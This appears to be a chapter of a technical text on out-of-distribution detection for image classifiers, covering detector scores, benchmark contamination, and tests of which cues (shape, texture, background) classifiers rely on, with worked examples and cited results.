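### Four common scores

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the classifier picks:

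MSP(x) = max over classes c of p(c)

The energy score uses the logits instead. The energy itself is the negative of this sum, so that familiar inputs have low energy:

energy score(x) = ln( the sum over classes c of exp(logit of c) )

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits gives three photographs these logits:

| Photograph | Logits for cat, dog, rabbit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
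| A tabby | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | 8.00 |
| A teapot | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2.68 |
| A cat, a dog and a rabbit together | 18, 17.5, 17 | 0.51 | 18.68 |

Each logit for the group of animals is 16 higher than the corresponding logit for the teapot. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two photographs have the same probabilities, but their energy scores differ by 16. With a threshold of 0.9, MSP flags both the teapot and the animals. With a threshold of 5, the energy score flags only the teapot and ranks the animals as more familiar than the tabby. That seems right for this photograph, but an odd texture that produced large logits for all three classes would get the same score.

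The other two scores use the features z. The Mahalanobis score compares z with the average features μ of each class:

Mahalanobis score(x) = − min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, so it describes how far they normally spread in each direction. Suppose the cat average is (0, 0) and the two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Photographs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the average. But their Mahalanobis terms are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is common in the first feature and very unusual in the second.

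The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class:

kNN score(x) = − ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the feature vector of the k-th nearest training example. If the three nearest examples are at distances 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the score is −0.2 for k = 1 and −1.1 for k = 3. With k = 1, a single stray fox in the training set would make similar foxes look familiar. A larger k protects against this.

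None of the four detectors is best in every case. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared many detectors on five classifiers, with eight OOD sets for each. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the classifiers. ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, a newer design than the ResNets.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
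| MSP | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| kNN | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |

The kNN score did worse than chance on ViT-B partly because the ImageNet detectors used only 1% of the training data for comparison. With all the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.778. Scaling the features to length 1 improved the Mahalanobis score on every classifier and is a reasonable default.

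How well a detector works also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and 21 detectors. As the versions became more accurate on familiar images, average OOD detection first improved and then got worse, so the most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best one to build a detector on.

### Unsure labels and unusual features

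*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing a different score is not enough, because users want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution and the existing scores measure other things. MSP and the energy score measure how strongly the network favours the trained classes, while Mahalanobis and kNN scores measure whether the features are unusual. Training a classifier only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a fox.

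Their simplest experiment shows this failure in the features. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Logit scores are computed from the classifier's features, so they fail whenever in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have overlapping features. They can also fail when the features differ. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers are unsure about these photographs even though they are in-distribution. Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside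 ImageNet's 1,000, and the AUROC was only about 0.6.

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by confidently labeling an unfamiliar input. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images (the FPR@95) across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets. Detectors using the energy score, the highest logit or the entropy of the probabilities also accepted more than 60% on average.

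Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate. The FPR@95 of its logit scores was 95–96% for sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83–88% in their table for QNLI, which consists of questions and Wikipedia sentences. The high SNLI figure is less of a concern because SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI. This makes it a covariate shift, and a user may well want the classifier to accept those sentences and answer.

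### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A detector can fail because the network discarded the relevant information or because the score makes poor use of it. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features which is which. No real detector has that advantage. They then divided the errors of the Mahalanobis score into parts:

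- The oracle's own shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, is the error from missing features.
- The improvement from keeping only the directions in feature space that work best for that OOD set is the error from irrelevant features.
- Whatever remains has other causes.

Suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.75, rising to 0.87 with the best directions, and the oracle reaches 0.95. Then irrelevant features account for 0.12 of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect AUROC, other causes for 0.08, and missing features for 0.05.

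On four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the best directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Larger networks lose less information, but the loss shrinks slowly with size. Even in ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data, missing features caused an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

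A linear oracle could miss information that a more flexible one would capture. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, checked this by using a small neural network as the oracle. The network's AUROC differed from the linear oracle's by only 0.023 on average, so a linear test is probably adequate for that benchmark.

The gap between oracles and detectors also appears in other kinds of data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested classifiers of images, text and scanned documents. A linear oracle with access to labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 settings. Detectors without those labels scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower on most near-OOD sets and 0.29 lower on the hardest.

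### Repairs that Li and colleagues tried

Adding a feature score to a logit score helped on some datasets and classifiers but not consistently. It can't help when inputs inside and outside the training distribution have overlapping features, because both scores then miss the same inputs.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD images. It improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in a new style or with added noise, because the classifier had learned to be unsure about too much. A related method adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like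 cups.

Another popular method measures the uncertainty that comes from limited data, for example by training an ensemble and seeing where its members disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the members might agree even about foxes, which would still be OOD. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

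These experiments show that none of the repairs is reliable in general. A detector may still be useful in an application that only needs to exclude inputs that are easy to recognize as unfamiliar.

### Later detectors

CORE, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, uses some of the information that logits leave out. It splits a feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weights and a residual perpendicular to it. It then checks whether the residual points in the same direction as the residuals of training examples from that class. Suppose the weights for "dog" are (1, 0, 0), and the residuals of training dogs mostly point along (0, 1, 0). A spaniel at (5, 2, 0) and a fox at (5, 0, 2) have the same "dog" logit, but the cosine similarity between the residual and (0, 1, 0) is 1 for the spaniel and 0 for the fox.

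CORE adds this similarity to the energy score after putting both on the same scale. Its average AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.806 for the energy score alone. But its average FPR@95 was 59.2%, and its advantage disappeared when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which has very similar images. The residual depends only on the features, so it cannot distinguish a dog from a cat if their features are the same.

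Better features can supply the missing information. On the same pair of datasets, the best detector that Yang and colleagues list for ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.795. Barkley and colleagues reached 0.943, without class labels, by using features from DINOv3-L, a large network trained on unlabeled images. With these features, a simple Mahalanobis score did about as well as a more elaborate one. However, such a detector describes DINOv3's features. Unless the classifier uses the same features, its own may not distinguish a fox that the detector flags from a dog.

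Even with good features, it can be hard to know what to compare an input with. Rozumnyi and colleagues showed this with SigLIP2-g, a network that matches images to words. A detector can divide an image's similarity to the names of the trained classes by its total similarity to those names and a list of other names. On their set of 655 images, the best scoring method that used no other names had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. Adding a list of similar-looking things that GPT wrote for each class lowered it to 51.3%, and using the correct names of the objects in the test set lowered it to 6.0%. The network could therefore separate most of these images from the trained classes, but only with a list of names that no user would have in advance.

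### Why likelihoods fail too

Flagging inputs that have a low likelihood under a generative model can miss OOD inputs. Such a model learns p(x), how probable each input is under the training distribution, but in practice it can give OOD inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones, as *DUO* (2026) notes.

One reason is that a likelihood is only half of what the decision requires. By Bayes' rule, how probable it is that x is OOD depends on the ratio

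p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although an input at 2 is much more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A model centred far to the left of all the data describes the familiar inputs terribly, but it ranks inputs from left to right and reaches 0.92.

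This conflict also occurs with real images. The Mahalanobis score amounts to a generative model of the features, with one bell-shaped cluster per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted ImageNet's features steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

Another difficulty is that the most likely point in high-dimensional data can be far from almost every sample. If we draw 10,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely single point is the one where every number is 0, but almost all samples are about 100 away from it. Statisticians call the region where samples fall the typical set. If the numbers were pixels, a uniform grey image would have the highest likelihood but look nothing like a sample.

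Whether testing for typicality instead of likelihood would catch the grey image depends on which properties someone chooses to test. A test that used the distance from 0 would catch it, but the image would look typical to a test that used the average of the 10,000 numbers, because that average is close to 0 for nearly every sample.

The level of detail matters in the same way. Suppose a collection is half dogs, from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half cats, from 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns a dog about a hundredth of the likelihood it assigns a cat. Those likelihoods are accurate, but they don't help identify a fox as outside the training distribution.

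How a generative model handles inputs outside its training distribution also depends on its design. Some models of raw pixels mostly learn the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in all natural images. The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection as out-of-distribution, but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct a texture from a noisy copy without having trained on any textures.

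Newer detectors take other measurements from generative models. Barkley and colleagues train a small diffusion model on a network's features and compute

T = ‖s‖² / κ

where s is the slope of the log density at a point and κ measures how sharply the density curves there. For the 10,000 normal numbers, T is the squared distance from 0 divided by 10,000, which is close to 1 for a real sample and 0 for the grey image. For other data the right value is not known beforehand, so the detector learns which values are normal from familiar examples.

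### What a missed dog reveals

A detector's mistakes are useful examples for understanding a classifier. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but the dogs that the detector missed suggest that the network had learned something cats share with dogs, perhaps fur or the outline of an animal. It never had to tell the two apart, so it did not learn to. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and found that it labelled dogs "truck" as confidently as it did real trucks.

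A detector can miss an input because the features lack the necessary information or because the score doesn't use it. The oracle test can show which is the case for a particular group, such as dogs. One trains a linear classifier to separate the features of a few hundred dog photographs from those of the cats. If it does no better than chance on new photographs, the features have probably lost the distinction, and another detector on the same features won't help. If it succeeds, the features contain the distinction, though the original classifier may not use it.

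A detector can miss some out-of-distribution inputs without causing harm. If every training photograph was taken by day, daylight does not help a classifier separate cats from dogs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that a classifier which keeps only the information it needs for its labels would discard such features entirely, and that even partial loss makes detection unreliable. A detector that relies on what such a classifier keeps could therefore miss night-vision images. But if the classifier still labels night-vision cats correctly, there may be no reason to flag them. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want predictions to stay the same under such changes, which makes the predictions a poor way to detect them.

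Flags need similar care, since about 5% of familiar inputs fall below the threshold by design. If MSP flags a photograph but the feature scores do not, the photograph may show a cat and a dog together. If only the feature scores flag it, it may show a hairless cat that the classifier recognizes easily. Neither photograph is OOD, and a collection of such flags is better evidence of gaps in the training set than of foreign inputs.

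### Explaining a flag with neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a detector whose score comes with examples, which give a reviewer more to work with than a number below a threshold. For each class other than the predicted one, the simplest version finds the closest training example that the classifier assigns to that class. It averages the distances from the input to these examples in feature space, then divides by the distance from the input to the average of all training features. If the closest examples of two other classes are 6 and 8 away and the average of the training features is 10 away, the score is 0.7. A low score means the input lies close to several other classes, which is more common for OOD inputs.

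On CIFAR-100, the method had an FPR@95 of 13.79%, compared with 50.45% for the next-best detector tested. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the best alternatives.

The method explains a flag by showing the closest training examples from the predicted class, called nearest like neighbours, and the closest from each other class, called nearest unlike neighbours. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it labelled "3". The nearest 3s did not look much like the 8. The 8 was closer to the 2s in feature space, but it did not look like a 2 either, so a reviewer could conclude that it belonged to a class the network had never seen.

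The paper also describes an oddly written 5 that the network labelled "0". The nearest 0s looked quite different from it, but its nearest unlike neighbours were 5s that clearly resembled it. A reviewer could supply the right label because the digit was only an unusual example of a class the network was trained on.

The distances alone would not have been enough to distinguish these cases, because both digits were closer to some other class than to the predicted one. The cases differed in whether a person could see a match. This visual check works for digits, which everyone can read, but may not work for tumours or rare birds. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have only case studies so far and have not tested the explanations on users.

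### OOD sets that contain familiar objects

A detector can also score badly because some test images are wrongly labelled as OOD. Balachandran summarises work from 2023 in which Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected popular OOD sets for ImageNet. In some of them, more than half of the images showed an object from one of ImageNet's own classes. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but its answer is scored as an error. If a fifth of an OOD set consists of these images, and a detector accepts 95% of them and 10% of the others, its measured FPR@95 is 27% instead of 10%. Bitterwolf's team released NINCO, an OOD set they had checked by hand.

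Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on eleven popular datasets and on cleaned samples from each. The best FPR@95 averaged about 23% over the full datasets and was 12.2% on the combined cleaned samples. The comparison is rough because the combined samples do not weight the datasets equally, but it suggests that contamination accounts for a good part of the apparent errors.

In-distribution data can also be contaminated with images that belong to none of its classes. After other researchers had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2,597 remained without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people examine each one using reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model. Of these images, 962 did show an ImageNet class and 655 clearly showed something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled "electric ray". The other 980 could not be settled.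 The 655 became a test set, which is unusually hard because earlier annotators had mistaken its images for ImageNet classes.

A low error can be misleading too. EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, much better than the classifiers that Li and colleagues had tested. But ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L was trained before it learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The images may therefore not have been outside its training distribution, even though their classes were not among the 1,000. Li and colleagues had already noticed that detection improves sharply for classifiers trained this way.

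### A trained class under the name of OOD

Balachandran found the opposite mistake in July 2026 while testing a detector on scanned documents from the tobacco industry. With memos as the near-OOD class, the AUROC was 0.326, which is worse than guessing. The detector tended to rank memos as more familiar than the documents it was supposed to recognize.

The detector was right to treat memos as familiar, because the classifier had trained on them and they were among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. When Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The AUROC of an ordinary Mahalanobis score also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937, so the problem was not specific to one detector. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the test setup before blaming the method.

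Balachandran used this case to design a test that does not require retraining the classifier. An oracle can easily separate a trained class, but a detector gives it scores similar to those of in-distribution data, so the test flags a set-up when the oracle's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best detector's is below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes of this kind and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct set-ups, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which is a difficult pair. Among 24 standard combinations of datasets, the test flagged only that same pair, so the mistake does not seem to be common in image benchmarks.

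A more reliable check is to fit the detector with and without the suspect class and compare the results. Across the 20 deliberate mistakes, the best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it.

### Detectors that learn the test set

Some detectors learn from examples of OOD data, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same OOD dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) suspected that such detectors learn to recognize the dataset. They fitted detectors with OOD images and tested them on new images from the same dataset, then repeated the test after excluding that entire dataset from the fitting. The table gives the average AUROC.

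| What the detector fits with OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset left out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weights for all the features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that performed best in the usual test did worse on a new dataset than a score fitted without any out-of-distribution (OOD) data. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the most useful directions in feature space differ between OOD sets. It also resembles the result for the RVL-CDIP classifiers that mostly separated old scans from modern documents.

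Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm in Lee and Kang's experiments. Anyone who fits more than one constant should hold out one whole dataset at a time and report the result on it.

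## Testing which features a classifier uses with unusual inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can also test what a classifier relies on. If every typical dog image shows the dog standing on grass, the classifier may rely on the grass. Researchers can test this with an image of a dog on a sofa or a lawn with no dog. They often call a property of an image, such as grass, fur pattern or outline, a "cue" to distinguish it from the features that a network computes.

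### The basketball class

For ImageNet's "basketball" class, Stock and Cisse picked prototypes and criticisms with their attack-step score, then counted how many of the photographs showed at least one black person and how many showed at least one white person.

| Photographs labelled "basketball" | With a black person | With a white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
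| Criticisms | About 20% | 90% |

A photograph can show both, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

The counts suggest, but don't establish, that the classifier associates basketball with black players. Photographs of black players might more often show professional games, so the classifier might be responding to the jerseys or the court instead. Stock and Cisse therefore collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. A ResNet-101 labelled every photograph of a black person in these pairs "basketball" and gave the other photographs different labels.

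This is much better evidence than the counts. Still, two photographs of different people also differ in pose, clothing and lighting, and pairs picked from the internet can't show how often skin colour changes the classifier's answer. Editing only the skin tone in a random sample of photographs would solve both problems.

Stock and Cisse did not know why the classifier had learned this, since black and white people appear about equally often in the training photographs of basketball. They suggest that black people appear less often in the other classes. Suppose 53% of basketball photographs show a black person but only 5% of the rest do. Seeing a black person then multiplies the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or about 11, even though the basketball class itself is nearly balanced. Finding such a cue in the data therefore requires comparing classes.

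They also report that the model very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball" and often labelled pictures of street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known dispute over tests of this kind is about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image, recognize objects by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs did much worse on them than people did, but this could have been because the networks had never seen a drawing. The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs but whose shape and texture disagree:

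1. They collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories. They kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly.
2. A style-transfer program redrew an object with the surface statistics of a texture, for example a cat with elephant skin.
3. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 images whose two categories were the same.
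4. Ten people and four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. People saw an image for a fifth of a second.

The result is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often named the shape.

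The preference for texture is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape share of 81%.

The measure is a ratio, so it does not show how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Limiting the answers to a few categories also changes the results. If a network's top three predictions are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not on the list, its answer counts as "cat". With the short list, ImageNet CNNs named the shape in 20% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. With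 all of ImageNet's classes, those figures fell to 4% and 21%.

### Preference and reliance

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would not show how much a classifier needs texture in ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier adds up two cues, each +1 for dog and −1 for cat, and answers "dog" if the total is positive:

total = shape + 2 × texture

For an image with the shape of a cat and the fur of a dog, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the classifier outputs "dog". Texture determines the output whenever the two cues conflict. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, so shape alone gives the right answer and removing the texture doesn't reduce accuracy.

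Conflict images can also understate how much a classifier relies on texture. Suppose the weights are 2 for shape and 1 for texture, but something hides the animal's outline in 30% of ordinary photographs. In conflict images with clear outlines, the classifier always follows the shape. If texture is removed from the ordinary photographs, though, it has to guess on the 30% with hidden outlines, so its accuracy falls by about 15 percentage points.

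Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore measured how much a classifier relies on each cue by weakening one cue at a time. They also objected to the cue-conflict images, because the transferred textures bring colours and bits of outline with them and fill the background as well as the object. People in the cue-conflict experiments had also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

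The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as ears and wheels. A smoothing filter weakened the texture while mostly preserving edges, and converting the photographs to grey removed the colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

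| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT, trained with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Breaking up local shapes did by far the most harm, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

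That conclusion assumes that the alterations were about equally severe, which they probably were not. The researchers found that smoothing with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. These percentages are also not on the same scale, because one measures fine detail and the other measures edges.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to provide a common scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, which do not come from a trained neural network. They then find the combinations of measurements that best separate the classes in the unaltered images, and calculate

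J = (spread between the class averages) / (spread within the classes)

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Each spread is a sum of squared distances, with one term per image. Suppose two cats score 1 and 3 on a single measurement and two dogs score 7 and 9. The class averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so the spread between classes is 4 × 3² = 36. Each score is 1 away from its class average, so the spread within classes is 4, and J is 36/4 = 9. If blurring changes the cats' scores to 2 and 4 and the dogs' to 6 and 8, J falls to 16/4 = 4, and the damage is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56.

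Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping that did similar damage. They concluded that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to the 2025 result.

Matching may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no false edges between pieces, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. In a pilot study with one strength of each alteration and no matching, the CNNs already kept less accuracy on average after blurring (68.3%) than after warping (72.3%), as did four of the five individually. Ordinary blur also softens fine outlines, so some of what counts as lost texture may be lost local shape. The researchers say that matching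 does not isolate the two cues perfectly and that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, dataset and measurements they used.

The three studies contradict each other less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue classifiers follow when shape and texture conflict. Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when each alteration removes information, and Jiang and colleagues made two such losses easier to compare. ImageNet CNNs can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still do badly on objects with scrambled parts. Whether they generally rely more on shape or on texture is unsettled, and may remain so until researchers agree on how to distinguish fine outlines from texture.

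### Changing the background

Backgrounds are easier to test because people mostly agree on where an object ends and its background begins. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some from the same class and some from a class chosen at random.

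A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects when placed on another background from the same class, and 76.3% when placed on a random background. Changing the background's class therefore lowered accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. Across the five ImageNet models tested, this effect ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. The ResNet-50's full drop of 19.9 points from the original photographs overstates the effect, because 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the same class, probably due in large part to rough edges and other traces of editing.

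Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. This percentage depends on how many backgrounds they tried, so it is a poor measure of the effect of a typical background. If each background had only a 0.1% chance of fooling the classifier, trying 2,000 of them would still fool it on 86% of objects. A more informative result is that a single insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

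When shown only the background, networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain useful information, but this doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. The size of the patch covering the object also gives a clue, so some of the information may not come from the scenery. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

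In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how classifiers' accuracy changes as objects fit their backgrounds less well. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured the distance between two classes by how much their last-layer weights differ, averaged over ten classifiers. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance between the inserted object's class and the photograph's original class grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest.

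The decline held after the researchers accounted for each object's size and position. It also held for distances based on several networks trained without labels, although fitting those distances required ImageNet's labels. With distances based on word meanings, the curve looked quite different. The result therefore applies to backgrounds that are wrong by a classifier's measure, which aren't necessarily the ones people would find strange. On a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

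A ViT divides an image into patches and combines them to produce its final answer. In some of the tested ViT's mistakes, many patches indicated the right object, but the network still gave another answer. The right class was among its top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. So a wrong answer on a strange background does not always mean that the network failed to detect the object.

Covering a cue works much like replacing it, as when Larson and Leach covered the identification codes in RVL-CDIP. For the cat and dog classifier, the basic test is to paste each dog onto another lawn and onto a sofa, then compare the two results with each other instead of with the result for the original photograph.

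### Inputs made by optimization

Instead of choosing a cue to test, one can let the classifier's own scores determine the input. In activation maximization, a program starts with an image, often random noise, and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that most increases a chosen output:

new image = old image + step size × (gradient of the output with respect to the pixels)

The output can be the logit for "dog" or the activity of a single unit inside the network. The result seems as if it should be the ideal dog, but it usually isn't. Suppose cats' snouts are about 3 cm long and dogs' about 6 cm, and a classifier computes

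dog logit − cat logit = 2 × (snout length − 4.5)

A typical dog has a difference of 3 and gets a probability of 0.95. An animal with a 20 cm snout has a difference of 31 and gets a probability of nearly 1, although no dog looks like that. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the program will keep lengthening the snout until something else stops it. Training rewarded the classifier for separating dogs from cats and did not penalize high scores for animals more extreme than any dog.

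In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that real networks assigned to a digit or an ImageNet class with more than 99% confidence. They used gradients and also an evolutionary search, which made random changes to images and kept those that raised the network's confidence. Some patterns contained a feature of the class, such as the yellow and black stripes of a school bus. The researchers concluded that the search only needed to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features its members usually have.

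The stripes in these fooling images suggest that the network treats yellow and black as a sign of a school bus, which one can test by recolouring real buses. Static is harder to learn from, because a person can't see what in it the network responds to.

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that high confidence far from the data is unavoidable for a large family of networks. These networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The main steps of the argument are:

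1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each.
2. Multiply an input by a growing number α. It moves outward in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region each logit has the form α × slope + constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its probability approaches 1.

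For example, suppose the logits along one line are 2α + 1 for cat and α + 4 for dog. At α = 1, the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.88. At α = 10, it gives cat a probability of 0.999. As α increases further, its confidence in cat keeps growing, even though the input moves further from every cat in the training set.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region. It shows that confidence doesn't have to fade with distance from the training data. It does not by itself show that a network will be confident about a strange photograph, because pixel values have a maximum, so α can't grow forever.

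Someone looking for typical dogs should therefore check the images with the highest dog scores before using them. The risk is smaller with real photographs, since none shows a dog with a 20 cm snout, but the highest-scoring ones may still show dogs with exaggerated traits. Choosing photographs near the middle of the class in feature space avoids this particular problem.

### What image generators add and hide

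Optimization can produce more natural pictures by adjusting the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses this approach to make prototypes for an already trained classifier without any photographs, which could help when the training data are private.

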